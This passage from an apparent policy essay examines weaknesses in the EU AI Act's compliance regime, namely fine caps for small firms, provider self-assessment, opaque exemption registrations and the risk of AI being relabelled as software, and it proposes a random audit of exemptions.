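Limiting fines to help small firms can weaken their incentive to answer honestly. A small company's fine cannot exceed a set percentage of its turnover, and the amendment gives somewhat larger firms the same protection. For a provider with sales of €2 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €60,000. If compliance costs €40,000, the chance of being caught would have to be above two-thirds for the fine alone to make compliance worthwhile. Lower fines are fair to small companies, but they have the same effect only if inspections are more frequent. Free test data or a public testing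 service would lower the cost of complying without weakening the deterrent.

### Providers still judge themselves

The opposite objection is that the Act leaves the decisive judgements to the provider, who gains from a favourable result. The provider chooses the fairness measure, decides how much risk is acceptable and signs the declaration. If inspections are rare, this process differs from ALTAI mainly in requiring more documentation. Evidence from elsewhere partly supports the objection. Some of EMNLP's compulsory checklists contradicted themselves, and most of the New York employers that answered researchers' enquiries said the law on bias audits did not apply to them.

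Under the Act, a provider that claims an exemption for a use listed in Annex III must write down its reasons and register the system. Authorities can ask for the reasons and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But the amendment removed the short summary of the reasons from the public register, so outsiders will see which condition a provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies. Registration also doesn't cover companies that decide their product is not an AI system or is unrelated to the listed uses. Some of FRA's interviewees believed their products were not AI systems, and FRA reports concern that developers could relabel AI as traditional software.

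I expect the legal duty to improve the evidence behind self-assessments more than the judgements in them. A provider that must keep signed test reports for ten years has a good reason to run the tests, and it is easier to prove that a report is false than that an opinion is too generous. It is much less certain that companies will classify their systems correctly. An authority could check this at little expense by drawing 100 exemptions at random from the register, getting the providers' full reasons, and having two officials classify each system separately without seeing the provider's conclusion. The rate at which the officials agree would measure how clear the rules are. Comparing their classifications with the providers' would give a first estimate of how often companies wrongly exempt themselves.
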